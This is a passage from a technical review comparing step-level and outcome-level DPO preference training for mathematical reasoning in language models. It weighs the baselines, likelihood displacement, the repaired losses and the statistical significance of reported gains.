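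It isn't clear why more pairs made the baseline worse. The extra pairs came from the same questions, so the model saw each question more often, and they increased the number of updates from about 375 to about 970. DPO can damage a model if it runs for too long. The seed may also have been unlucky, since each score comes from one run. Whatever the cause, a researcher who had trained both baselines would use the one with fewer pairs, and Step-Controlled DPO has no clear advantage over it on MATH for this model.

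Step-level and outcome-level pairs gave almost the same results on MetaMath-Mistral-7B. Lu and colleagues trained this model with a $\beta$ of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the other models, and a higher $\beta$ keeps a model closer to its starting point. That may be why every method raised its MATH score by about a point or less. Its GSM8K score rose by 3 to 4 points, but the two kinds of pair still finished only 0.3 points apart.

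Lu and colleagues also tested the 20-billion-parameter model on three Chinese datasets. Step-Controlled DPO beat the data-equal run by 0.5 points on APE210K, 1.0 on CMATH and 4.4 on MGSM-zh. MGSM-zh has only 250 problems, so the 4.4-point gain amounts to 11 more correct answers and could be chance.

Most items on the checklist are equal here: starting model, questions, number of pairs, updates, $\beta$ and source of labels. Step-level training even used less text, because shared prefixes cancel in the loss, and probably fewer different correct solutions. But the sampling temperature was still different, at 1.1 or higher for the rejected endings in the shared-prefix pairs and 1 for the rejected solutions in the outcome-level pairs. A run with shared prefixes at temperature 1 would show whether the prefix or the temperature matters.

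The team also looked at which tokens each trained model penalised in wrong solutions. One solution misreads "4 less than a dozen" as 4 × (12 − 4). The model trained with Step-Controlled DPO penalised that expression, and the one trained with DPO did not. This fits the argument that shared-prefix pairs focus training on the mistake, but the paper shows only two such examples, which the team chose.

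### Rebuilding the same pairs in *Self-Explore*

Hwang and colleagues came closest to varying only the type of pair. They started with a set of outcome-level pairs and converted each one into a step-level pair, using only the model and the answer key.

For each rejected solution, the model wrote four rollouts from every step. The "first pit" was the first step from which none of the four reached the right answer, and that step alone became the new rejected text. The new preferred text was a complete correct ending sampled from the point just before the pit. In the bakery problem, after "32 rolls remain", the model would learn to prefer a complete correct ending to the single step "a quarter of 72". The team discarded pairs that had no pit, so the step-level set was slightly smaller.

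On DeepSeek-Math-7B, the team also trained two variants, which change how much of each text the pair contains:

| Pairs | Preferred text | Rejected text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-level | Whole solution | Whole solution | 74.83 | 34.92 |
| Main method | Whole ending | One step | 78.47 | 37.68 |
| One step each | One step | One step | 75.74 | 35.76 |
| Whole endings | Whole ending | Whole ending | 75.89 | 36.82 |

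The main method beat outcome-level DPO by 3.6 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH, and both differences are significant. It also beat outcome-level DPO on the other two models, Mistral-7B and Llemma-7B.

The variant with one step on each side uses the same kind of pair as Step-DPO, but labels the steps with rollouts instead of GPT-4. Its lead on MATH is 0.84 points, nearly the same as Lai and colleagues found for Qwen2-7B. The match could be luck, since each result comes from a single run, but it suggests that Step-DPO's small lead doesn't depend on GPT-4's labels. The best result came from a design that Lai and colleagues did not test, in which the preferred text continues to the answer.

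The outcome-level baseline was weak in two ways. It raised the MATH score by only 0.1 points, from 34.82 to 34.92. Hwang and colleagues also built the original outcome-level pairs by matching each right solution with the wrong one that differed most from it in wording. Earlier work on DPO supported this choice, but it leaves little identical text to cancel in the loss, so the loss penalises correct steps in the rejected solution about as much as it can. The lead of step-level pairs might be smaller if the outcome-level pairs were matched differently.

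The team tuned both sides fairly evenly, trying three learning rates for DPO training, running three passes over the data and reporting the best performance. If they used the test problems to choose the best result, both sides' scores are somewhat too high.

Hwang and colleagues ran a side experiment that gives a rough idea of the noise. They trained Mistral-7B with their method four times, using 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per step and changing nothing else. The scores showed no trend but varied by up to 1.1 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on MATH. If that variation is mostly luck, the two variants' leads of 0.9 and 1.1 points on GSM8K could also be luck, while the main method's lead is well outside that range.

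### Equal text instead of equal pairs

Zhao and colleagues compared two runs that use the same reference solutions. The outcome-level DPO run pairs a whole reference solution, as the preferred response, with a wrong solution sampled from a model. The "all-steps" run cuts each reference solution into steps and makes a pair from each step. Both runs therefore train on the same preferred text, but a ten-step solution yields one pair for the first run and ten for the second. Unless the team adjusted the batch size or the number of passes, the all-steps run also got many more updates.

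ISLA, the full method, trains on far less text because it keeps only the highest-scoring steps, and its averages are higher still:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | All-steps DPO | ISLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.2 | 33.0 | 38.4 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 44.5 | 45.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.6 | 52.5 | 53.7 | 55.0 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, ISLA worked best with about 6,000 selected steps. The training set has about 10,000 problems, so if the DPO run used one pair per problem, ISLA outperformed it with fewer pairs as well as less text. Selecting steps adds 0.6 to 1.3 points over using all of them, an effect of choosing good steps that is separate from the effect of comparing steps.

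The largest lead, 5.4 points for all-steps DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, is also the hardest to interpret. Before training, this model scored 3.2% on GSM8K, while the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 72.9%. DPO alone raised the smaller model's score to 63.2%. Preference training on a few thousand problems is unlikely to teach a model that much arithmetic. The model could probably already solve many of the problems but did not write its answers in a form the scoring program recognised. All-steps training gives every solution a separate pair for its last step, where the answer appears, so its lead may simply come from teaching the format better.

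The other two models started from normal scores, and all-steps DPO had smaller leads over DPO, of 1.0 and 1.2 points. For the 3-billion-parameter model, most of the lead came from GSM8K, where all-steps DPO was 4.4 points ahead. Its average lead on the other five tests was 0.3 points, and DPO did better on two of them. With a plain average of six tests, some of which have only a few hundred problems, a lead probably has to be around 2 points to be significant, so neither result is clear.

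All-steps DPO outperformed the DPO run despite having noisier labels. Nobody checked that its rejected steps were wrong, whereas the rejected solutions in the DPO run all end in wrong answers. Without that check, the result can't support the usual explanation for step-level gains, that the training pinpoints errors. The model may have learned from being shown, at each step, how the reference differs from what it would have written itself.

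The reference solutions also make this an unusual baseline, because in most outcome-level training the model generates both solutions in a pair. Here Qwen2.5-7B had failed every problem, so the correct solutions had to come from elsewhere. Lai and colleagues found that Step-DPO worked better with preferred steps from the model itself. If outside text hurts training more when it is a whole solution than when it is a single step, the DPO run was at a disadvantage that ordinary outcome-level training avoids.

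### Tests by other teams

Each of these experiments was run by the people who invented the step-level method being tested. By contrast, Lin and Mohsin and colleagues did not invent Step-DPO and treated both it and DPO as methods to beat, so they had a reason to want both scores low but not to favor either method.

Lin found the smallest difference. With Qwen2-7B-Instruct as the starting model, Step-DPO scored 82.1% on GSM8K and 55.1% on MATH, against 81.9% and 54.6% for DPO. The lead is about 3 problems on GSM8K and 25 on MATH, too few to count as evidence on their own. SimPO, which divides a response's log-probability by its length and uses no reference model, scored 82.1% and 54.9%, so changing the loss raised the scores nearly as much as changing the pairs.

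Lin's figures also show why scores from different papers should not be compared. The starting model gets 54.2% on MATH in Lin's test, but Lai and colleagues list it at 49.6%. This 4.6-point gap must come from differences in how the tests were run, and it is larger than any lead on MATH in the table.

Mohsin and colleagues trained models on 450 problems. For the step-level run, they first trained a process reward model on rollouts from these problems and used it to label the steps. Step-DPO beat DPO by 0.6 to 1.5 points in all seven available comparisons, which covered three models and three collections of difficult problems.

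However, each test has only 150 problems, so one problem is worth 0.67 points. If the scores were independent, a lead on DeepMath would need to be at least 10 points to be significant. The DPO scores are averages over three training seeds, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.5 points for DeepSeek-R1, but averaging over seeds doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

Mohsin and colleagues say the starting models' scores come from a single deterministic pass, but they list 64.2% for DeepSeek-R1 on DeepMath. The closest scores such a pass can give on 150 problems are 64.0% and 64.7%. Some detail of the testing must differ from the description, so these results deserve less weight than their consistency suggests.

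In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) also compared DPO and Step-DPO with their own method, which weights every step of a solution by a reward. They tested two models that Lai and colleagues had trained with Step-DPO and released. They report that their method beat both, but this does not show whether DPO or Step-DPO was better.

Xu and colleagues also used the public code and data to apply Step-DPO to two models that Lai and colleagues had not tried, MetaMath-Mistral-7B and a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. Other models had presumably written the preferred steps in that data, which may have put Step-DPO at a disadvantage.

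### How much the leads add up to

Seven comparisons in the table use the full MATH test and equal or nearly equal numbers of pairs. In these, step-level pairs lead by 0.3 to 2.8 points, with a median of 1.6. The median falls to 0.8 if each of the four models from Lu and colleagues is compared with the better of its two DPO runs, which changes their leads to 2.0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 points. Choosing the better baseline after seeing the test scores is slightly unfair to the step-level side, so the best estimate is probably between the two medians.

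The direction of the difference is more certain than its size. If the kind of pair made no difference, all seven comparisons would favour step-level pairs only once in 128 times. But that calculation assumes the seven experiments are independent, and four of them come from one team using one recipe. It also leaves out selection. A team whose step-level method only ties with DPO will probably change the method or drop the project, so ties and losses are less likely to be published.

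Developers also tend to spend more time tuning their own method than the one they compare it with. This problem is less likely to affect the results from Lin and from Mohsin and colleagues. Their leads are 0.5 points on MATH and 0.6 to 1.5 points on the smaller tests, mostly below the higher median.

With equal numbers of pairs, step-level pairs probably give a small advantage, about one point on MATH for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. *Self-Explore*'s main method may have a larger advantage, but it has only been compared with a baseline that barely improved on its starting model. Better training of the outcome-level model could remove a one-point advantage.

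## How well the outcome-level baseline was trained

Two teams used DPO to train the same model, Qwen2-7B-SFT, on outcome-level pairs and got very different scores on MATH. Lai and colleagues report 55.0%, slightly above the starting model's score, and Xu and colleagues report 20.0%. This 35-point gap is more than twenty times the median lead of step-level pairs in the matched comparisons.

Xu and colleagues compared DPO and Step-DPO on four starting models. For the last two in the table, they tested the Step-DPO models that Lai and colleagues had released. The table gives accuracy in percent.

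| Starting model | MATH before | DPO | Step-DPO | GSM8K before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 77.7 | 70.7 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 86.6 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 88.3 | 27.3 | 88.4 |

(The paper prints the MATH drop for Qwen2-7B-SFT as 23.9 points, but 53.9 − 20.0 is 33.9. The text also puts the score at around 20%, so the printed drop is probably the mistake.)

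Step-DPO scores between 1.2 and 34.9 points higher than DPO on MATH. But Step-DPO changed the starting models' scores by only −0.8 to +1.2 points, so for three of the four models, most of the gap comes from DPO lowering the score. On DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT, which DPO did not make worse, DPO scored higher than Step-DPO on GSM8K.

Lu and colleagues also list MetaMath-Mistral-7B at 28.2% on MATH before preference training, and their larger outcome-level run raised it to 29.0%. Step-DPO's 28.9% is therefore about equal to their outcome-level result, although it is 4.1 points higher than the other team's DPO baseline.

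### What differed between the two runs

Neither paper lists the settings of its DPO baseline separately. If each team gave DPO the same settings as its other preference training, the two runs on Qwen2-7B-SFT differed in almost everything except the learning rate:

| | Lai and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 5,000 | Up to 16 per problem |
| $\beta$ | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Passes over the data | 8 | 1 |
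| Batch size | 128 | 64 |
| Choice of pairs | Unclear | Best-scored right solutions with worst-scored wrong ones |
| MATH after DPO | 55.0% | 20.0% |

Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each problem and scored them with a process reward model. They paired the four highest-scoring correct solutions with the four lowest-scoring incorrect ones. Their problems came from Lai and colleagues' dataset of about 10,000 examples, so the run could have had as many as 160,000 pairs and 2,500 updates, compared with about 310 for Lai and colleagues.

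The lower $\beta$ also allows much more drift. A pair loses most of its weight in the update once its margin reaches 2. This requires a gap of 5 between the log-ratios of the two solutions when $\beta$ is 0.4 and a gap of 40 when it is 0.05, so training at the lower value keeps pushing the solutions apart for much longer.

The pairs alone probably didn't cause the collapse, because Full-Step-DPO, which weights each step by a reward, apparently used the same pairs and settings and reached 55.4%. The settings could still have contributed, since settings that work well with one loss can ruin a model trained with another.

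Lai and colleagues' baseline may have had the opposite problem. Whole solutions produce larger margins than single steps because shifts add up across tokens. An average shift of 0.02 per token adds up to 0.6 over a 30-token step and 6 over a 300-token solution. If they used a $\beta$ of 0.4 for DPO as well, whole-solution pairs would have lost most of their weight after a small change in the model. That would fit the baseline's gain of only 0.2 points. So neither experiment shows how well outcome-level pairs work with training settings that suit them.

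### How the preferred solution loses probability

A collapse like this could come from a known weakness of DPO, which is that its loss can fall while both solutions in a pair become less likely. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may be worse than either solution. Neither paper reports how the solutions' probabilities changed during training.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. They produced it by training models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes".

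The reason is that similar tokens have similar vectors. The model computes a vector from the text so far and scores each possible next token by the dot product of that vector with the token's vector. A DPO update moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the preferred token "No" is (−1, 0), the rejected token "Never" is (−1.2, −0.5), and a third token, "Yes", is (1, 0). The update points along (0.2, 0.5), which changes the scores by −0.2 for "No", −0.49 for "Never" and +0.2 for "Yes". "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but less likely relative to "Yes". If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, ten such updates leave "No" at about 0.13 and "Yes" at about 0.86.

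Right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in a single number. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) studied similar pairs outside mathematics, where a good and a bad command to a software tool might differ in one value, and found that DPO made the good commands less likely. On GSM8K, *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) found that right and wrong solutions both became less likely while Llama-3-8B was trained with DPO. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) found a milder effect on reasoning problems. Late in training, the reward of the preferred solutions stopped growing while that of the rejected ones fell sharply.

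Step-level pairs may avoid this problem because they are short, not because their texts are more distinct. "A quarter of 32, which is 8" and "a quarter of 72, which is 18" are nearly identical. Razin and colleagues predict displacement with a score that sums the model's vectors along each text, takes the dot product of the two sums and subtracts the squared length of the preferred text's sum. If all the vectors were the same unit vector, the score for a preferred solution of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 340 would be $300 \times 340 - 300^2 = 12{,}000$. For steps of 30 and 34 tokens, it would be only 120. Real vectors vary, and Razin and colleagues did not test mathematics, so this is only a possible explanation for why whole solutions suffer more.

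### Repairing the loss

The best-tested repair adds an SFT term for the preferred solution. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used this loss, where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred solution and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

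The new term is large when the preferred solution is unlikely, so lowering both probabilities no longer reduces the loss so easily.

Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and used only final answers as labels. For GSM8K, they sampled 30 solutions to each training problem and made about 10 pairs per problem, for a total of 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
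|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1 | 17.7 |

On the same pairs, the added term raised the score by 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH. Both gains are far too large to be explained by chance in which problems were tested. Starting DPO from a model already fine-tuned on the preferred solutions didn't help, so the term has to be applied during preference training.

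The MATH result is less impressive when compared with SFT, which scored only 0.9 points lower without using any wrong solutions. On GSM8K, the repaired loss beat SFT by 7.9 points, so the wrong solutions clearly helped there.

On GSM8K, the preferred solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the added term, as expected. On MATH, their probability rose slightly under plain DPO, but accuracy still did not improve, so DPO can fail even when that probability does not fall.

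DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty only when the preferred solution becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected solutions, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_w - r_l - \lambda \max(0, -r_w)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that this does not fully solve the problem. They consider a reference model that gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The table shows the losses for three possible results of training, with $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$, treating each answer as one token.

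| Preferred / rejected probability after training | DPO | DPO-Positive | DPO with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.05 | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.849 |
| 0.2 / 0.001 | 0.517 | 0.671 | 2.126 |
| 0.2 / 0.000001 | 0.292 | 0.392 | 1.901 |

The top row is clearly the best result, because the preferred answer has become twice as likely, but plain DPO gives it the highest loss of the three. DPO-Positive gives the top row a lower loss than the middle row, but it gives the lowest loss to the bottom row, where the rejected answer has almost vanished. A larger $\lambda$ delays this without preventing it. The top row gets the lowest loss only when the SFT term is added.

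Cho and colleagues, who propose their own repair, also object to the SFT term. They calculate that with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$ it contributes at least ten times as much as DPO to the update of the preferred answer, which could pull the model far from its starting point. But they leave out Pang and colleagues' division by length. For a 200-token solution, the SFT term's weight is $1/200 = 0.005$, while DPO's is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ at the start of training. The SFT term's weight is larger only when the margin exceeds about 2.9.

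SimPO instead divides the log-probabilities inside the comparison by length, which stops long solutions from producing large margins merely because they are long. But the loss still depends only on a difference, and *ChainPrune* (2026) notes that the probabilities of both solutions often rise or fall together under SimPO as well as DPO. In Lin's comparison, SimPO scored 0.3 points higher than DPO on MATH, which is too little to show that it helps.

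Tuning $\beta$ is the simplest remedy. Pang and colleagues tried four values between 0.05 and 1.0 and chose 0.1. Comparing Lai and colleagues' baseline with Xu and colleagues' suggests that $\beta$ matters a great deal, but so many other settings differed that the effect of $\beta$ alone is unknown.

Choosing pairs whose two responses are less similar may also help. When Razin and colleagues trained a model to refuse unsafe requests, removing the most similar pairs worked better than adding an SFT term. But wording may be a poor guide to which pairs to remove. Their similarity score, which is based on the model's internal vectors, identified the harmful pairs, while measures based on shared tokens did not. Hwang and colleagues' weak outcome-level baseline already used pairs chosen for their different wording.

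### How far outcome-level pairs can go

DPO can work well on whole solutions without any of these changes to the loss. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, sampled eight solutions to each MATH training problem and paired a random right one with a random wrong one. After one round of DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 64.2% to 74.2% on MATH-500 and from 86.4% to 89.8% on GSM8K.

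The gains depended strongly on the starting model. Averaged over four tests, the score rose by 6.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.7 for Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Using a process reward model to choose the pairs made little difference. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 62.8% with it and 63.0% with random pairs. The best rule for choosing pairs reached 64.0% by also rejecting wrong solutions that the process reward model had scored highly.

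Training seems to have made Qwen2.5-7B more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems. Before training, it solved 87.8% of MATH-500 problems at least once in eight attempts, and after training it solved 87.6%. Preference training of this kind may mainly teach a model to choose good solutions it could already write.

Repeating the process helps further, because the updated model makes new mistakes to learn from. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which DPO with fresh pairs in each round did much better than DPO on a fixed set. Pang and colleagues' model improved from 73.1% to 81.6% on GSM8K over four rounds, and from 17.7% to 20.8% on MATH over three. A second round gave 78.0% on GSM8K, while doubling the pairs in a single round gave only 74.8%, so most of the gain came from updating the model.

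Tu and colleagues ran six rounds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 8,000 of the harder MATH problems and an answer key. They raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 in the later rounds to get more varied solutions. The resulting model, DPO-VP, is close to two models that other teams trained from the same starting point with reinforcement learning, SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR:

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | Average |
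|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.8 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 37.5 | 16.7 | 32.0 |
| DPO-VP | 74.8 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 67.5 | 26.7 | 48.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 77.2 | 33.5 | 37.6 | 62.5 | 33.3 | 48.8 |
| PURE-VR | 79.8 | 36.8 | 41.9 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 47.7 |

The averages look close partly because they give two small tests, AMC 2023 (40 problems) and AIME 2024 (30 problems), as much weight each as MATH-500. Without those two tests, DPO-VP averages 49.0%, SimpleRL-Zero 49.4% and PURE-VR 52.8%. Reinforcement learning may therefore still be somewhat better, and Tu and colleagues expect DPO to fall behind in longer training because it explores too little.

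Even so, outcome-level pairs raised the average by 16 points. Part of this gain may come from the model learning to stop once it has answered. In one example from the paper, the starting model answers the question and then continues into unrelated problems, while DPO-VP checks its answer once and stops. Tu and colleagues did not train a step-level model, so the experiment can't show which kind of pair is better. But outcome-level training can gain far more than the 0.1 or 0.2 points that the baselines gained in *Self-Explore* and the smaller Step-DPO comparison.

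### Against a repaired baseline

Few studies compare step-level pairs with a repaired outcome-level loss. Lai et al., Lu et al. and Hwang et al. all used plain DPO as the baseline. The closest test is in *Critical Tokens Matter*, whose token-level method, cDPO, trains on pairs of whole solutions but gives more weight to the tokens in the wrong solution that seem to cause the error.

The team trained one model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones to find those tokens. A token counts as more suspect if the model trained on incorrect solutions gives it a high probability and the other model doesn't. The table gives average accuracy over Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-Math-7B.

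| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 70.5 | 29.4 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 75.4 | 32.3 |
| cDPO | 77.2 | 33.4 |

cDPO leads plain DPO by 6.7 points on GSM8K and 4.0 on MATH-500, but only by 1.8 and 1.1 points when an SFT term is added to the DPO loss. The SFT term alone closes nearly three quarters of the gap on both tests, without any information about where the errors are.

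Part of cDPO's remaining lead may come from its higher learning rate rather than from finding the right tokens. The team doubled the rate because cDPO's weights shrink the contribution of incorrect solutions. But correct solutions keep their full weight, so they had twice as much influence on each update as in the other runs. The lead on MATH-500 also varies by model, from 1.8 points for Llama-3-70B to 0.2 for DeepSeek-Math-7B, a difference of one problem.

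If adding an SFT term to the outcome-level loss shrank Step-DPO's lead by the same proportion, a one-point lead on MATH would fall to about a quarter of a point, or about 13 of the 5,000 test problems. This is only a guess, because Step-DPO and cDPO use different pairs, and an SFT term might improve step-level training too. A fair test would add the term to both step-level and outcome-level training and tune $\beta$ separately for each.

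## Whether finer units or better-chosen steps explain the gain

Step-level training usually compares shorter pieces of text than outcome-level training does, and it also selects the pieces that seem to matter most, such as the first wrong step. Either difference could explain its lead of about one point on MATH. An experimenter can separate the two by training one model on selected steps and another on the same amount of text from random steps.

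### Selected steps against random ones

Zhao and colleagues ran this comparison for ISLA. Their selection rule gives every step of a reference solution a score:

$$\text{score} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) \times (-\overline{\log p})$$

$A_{\text{before}}$ is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer when started just before the step, and $A_{\text{after}}$ is the share when started just after it. The other factor is the step's negative average log-probability per token, which is large when the model assigns the step a low probability. The team capped this factor because the most unlikely steps were often off-topic or malformed.

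Suppose that in the bakery problem the step "a quarter of 32, which is 8" raises the success rate from 0.3 to 0.8 and has an average log-probability of −0.9. Its score is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the last step, "32 − 8 = 24", raises the rate from 0.95 to 1 and has an average log-probability of −0.1, its score is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. ISLA keeps the steps with the highest scores.

The table gives average accuracy over six tests, in percent. Each step-level run used 12% as many preferred tokens as the DPO run.

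| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on whole solutions | 52.5 | 44.5 |
| Random steps | 52.0 | 42.6 |
| Steps the model finds least likely | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| Steps that raise the success rate most | 54.2 | 45.0 |
| ISLA (both criteria) | 55.0 | 46.1 |

For both models, training on random steps did worse than training on whole solutions. Selected steps beat random ones by 3.0 and 3.5 points, although both sets were step-level and had the same amount of text. Training on all the steps, with eight times as much text, beat random steps by only 1.7 and 2.9 points, so choosing steps well helped more than adding text.

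The random run used much less text than DPO, so its result does not prove that short units are useless. With equal preferred text, all-steps training scored about a point higher than DPO. That gap is the best estimate here of what the smaller unit adds by itself, though the all-steps run probably also got more updates.

The result was different for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 20% of the tokens, random steps averaged 37.7% against 33.0% for DPO, and ISLA scored only 1.5 points higher than random steps. But much of this model's improvement probably came from learning the answer format, which random steps may teach just as well as selected ones.

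Chance probably doesn't explain the whole effect of selection. On the 3-billion-parameter model, ISLA beat random selection by a significant 5.3 points on GSM8K. On the 7-billion-parameter model, about 1.2 points of the 3.0-point gain come from Minerva Math, a test with only 272 problems. However, ISLA beat random selection on that model at all four training sizes tested, from 2,000 to 8,000 steps.

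Zhao and colleagues also selected steps with two process reward models trained on PRM800K, the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. Those runs averaged 54.1% and 53.8%, better than selecting steps at random but no better than ISLA, which scores steps using only rollouts and an answer key.

### Weighting every step

Full-Step-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, keeps all the steps and gives some more influence than others. It changes the gradient of the DPO loss, which is the direction of each parameter update:

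$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[u\Big(\sum_i a_i\, g(w_i) - \sum_i b_i\, g(l_i)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $w_i$ and $l_i$ are step $i$ of the preferred and rejected solutions, and $g$ is the gradient of a step's log-probability given everything before it. The factor $u$ is the usual weight of the pair, $\sigma$ of the negative margin. The numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the new step weights for the preferred and rejected solutions. They depend on the score $r_i$, between 0 and 1, that a process reward model gives each step:

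$$a_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}, \qquad b_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

High-scoring steps therefore count most in the preferred solution, and low-scoring steps count most in the rejected one. Xu and colleagues call $\gamma$ the temperature. The table uses invented scores to show its effect on the faulty bakery solution.

| Step | Score | Weight at $\gamma = 0$ | Weight at $\gamma = 0.5$ | Weight at $\gamma = 10$ |
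|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 12 = 72 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 72 − 40 = 32 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| A quarter of 72 is 18 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 32 − 18 = 14 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

At zero, all steps in a solution have equal weight, and Xu and colleagues treat this as ordinary DPO. But DPO gives every step a weight of 1, while Full-Step-DPO divides a total weight of 1 among the steps. The two therefore match exactly, apart from a constant factor, only if all solutions have the same number of steps.

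As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, a single step in each solution gets all the weight. Xu and colleagues compare this limit to Step-DPO, but the lowest-scoring step may not be the first wrong one. In the table, it is the last step, which does correct arithmetic on a wrong number. The two selected steps may also come from different points in the reasoning.

On MetaMath-Mistral-7B, emphasising some steps improved accuracy, but relying on one step alone gave lower accuracy than using all of them with moderate weights. This counts against the idea that a smaller unit is always better.

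The main experiments used $\gamma = 0.5$, so no step can count more than $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as much as another in the same solution. Such a small difference seems unlikely to explain the 35-point gap between Full-Step-DPO and plain DPO on Qwen2-7B-SFT. Dividing a fixed total weight among the steps may matter more, because it stops long solutions from dominating the updates. The run at $\gamma$ near zero keeps that division, which makes it a better baseline than plain DPO for judging the step scores.

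The step scores need no step annotation. Xu and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen2-7B-SFT and labelled every step 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. In the faulty bakery solution, even "6 × 12 = 72" gets a 0. But it also appears in many correct solutions, where it gets a 1, so the scorer learns to estimate roughly how often solutions containing that step succeed. Using extra rollouts to make the labels more precise changed accuracy by only about a point when the scorer picked the best of 15 solutions.

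Some of the gain may still come from using a stronger model as the scorer. The scorer was a version of Qwen2-7B-SFT, and the team apparently used it for all four models. Full-Step-DPO raised MATH accuracy by 2.3 and 2.4 points on the two weaker models and by 1.5 on each of the two stronger ones.

### Adding finer pairs to coarser ones

Lin's MDPO combines three kinds of preference pair. Solution pairs are ordinary outcome-level pairs. Inference pairs start from a step after which more rollouts fail, and contrast the faulty continuation with one that reaches the right answer. Calculation-step pairs contrast a step containing an arithmetic error with a corrected version. GPT-4 finds and fixes these errors.

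Lin added these to the training of Qwen2-7B-Instruct one kind at a time and tested on GSM8K. The score rose from 81.7% to 82.5% with solution pairs, to 83.2% with inference pairs as well, and to 83.4% with all three kinds. These gains could come from more training rather than finer units, because each stage kept the earlier pairs and added more, up to 30,000 in total.

The gains are also small, at about 11, 9 and 3 problems. Lin's SimPO baseline should be nearly the same as training on solution pairs alone, because MDPO uses a SimPO-style loss. But the baseline scored 82.1%, a difference of 0.4 points, which is twice the gain from adding calculation-step pairs.

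A model trained only on calculation-step pairs scored 45.5% on GSM-HARD, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, compared with 42.9% for Step-DPO and 42.6% for DPO. Step-DPO also compares single steps, so the size of the unit can't explain the 2.6-point gap between it and the calculation-step model. The choice of errors might explain it, but so might the training problems with larger numbers that Lin added, since they resemble the test problems.

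Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPPD*, kept the unit fixed and changed how hard the training pushes on each pair. Their pairs contain two continuations of the same prefix whose scores from a process reward model, $V_w$ and $V_l$, differ by more than 0.5. With $m$ for the usual DPO margin, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(m - \gamma(V_w - V_l)\big)$$

where $\gamma$ now sets the strength of the adjustment. In one of their examples, the preferred step scores 0.934 and the rejected one, which multiplies 100 by 28 and gets 1,400, scores 0.258. With $\gamma = 1$, this pair starts training with a weight of 0.66 instead of 0.5. The larger the difference in scores, the more the pair counts.

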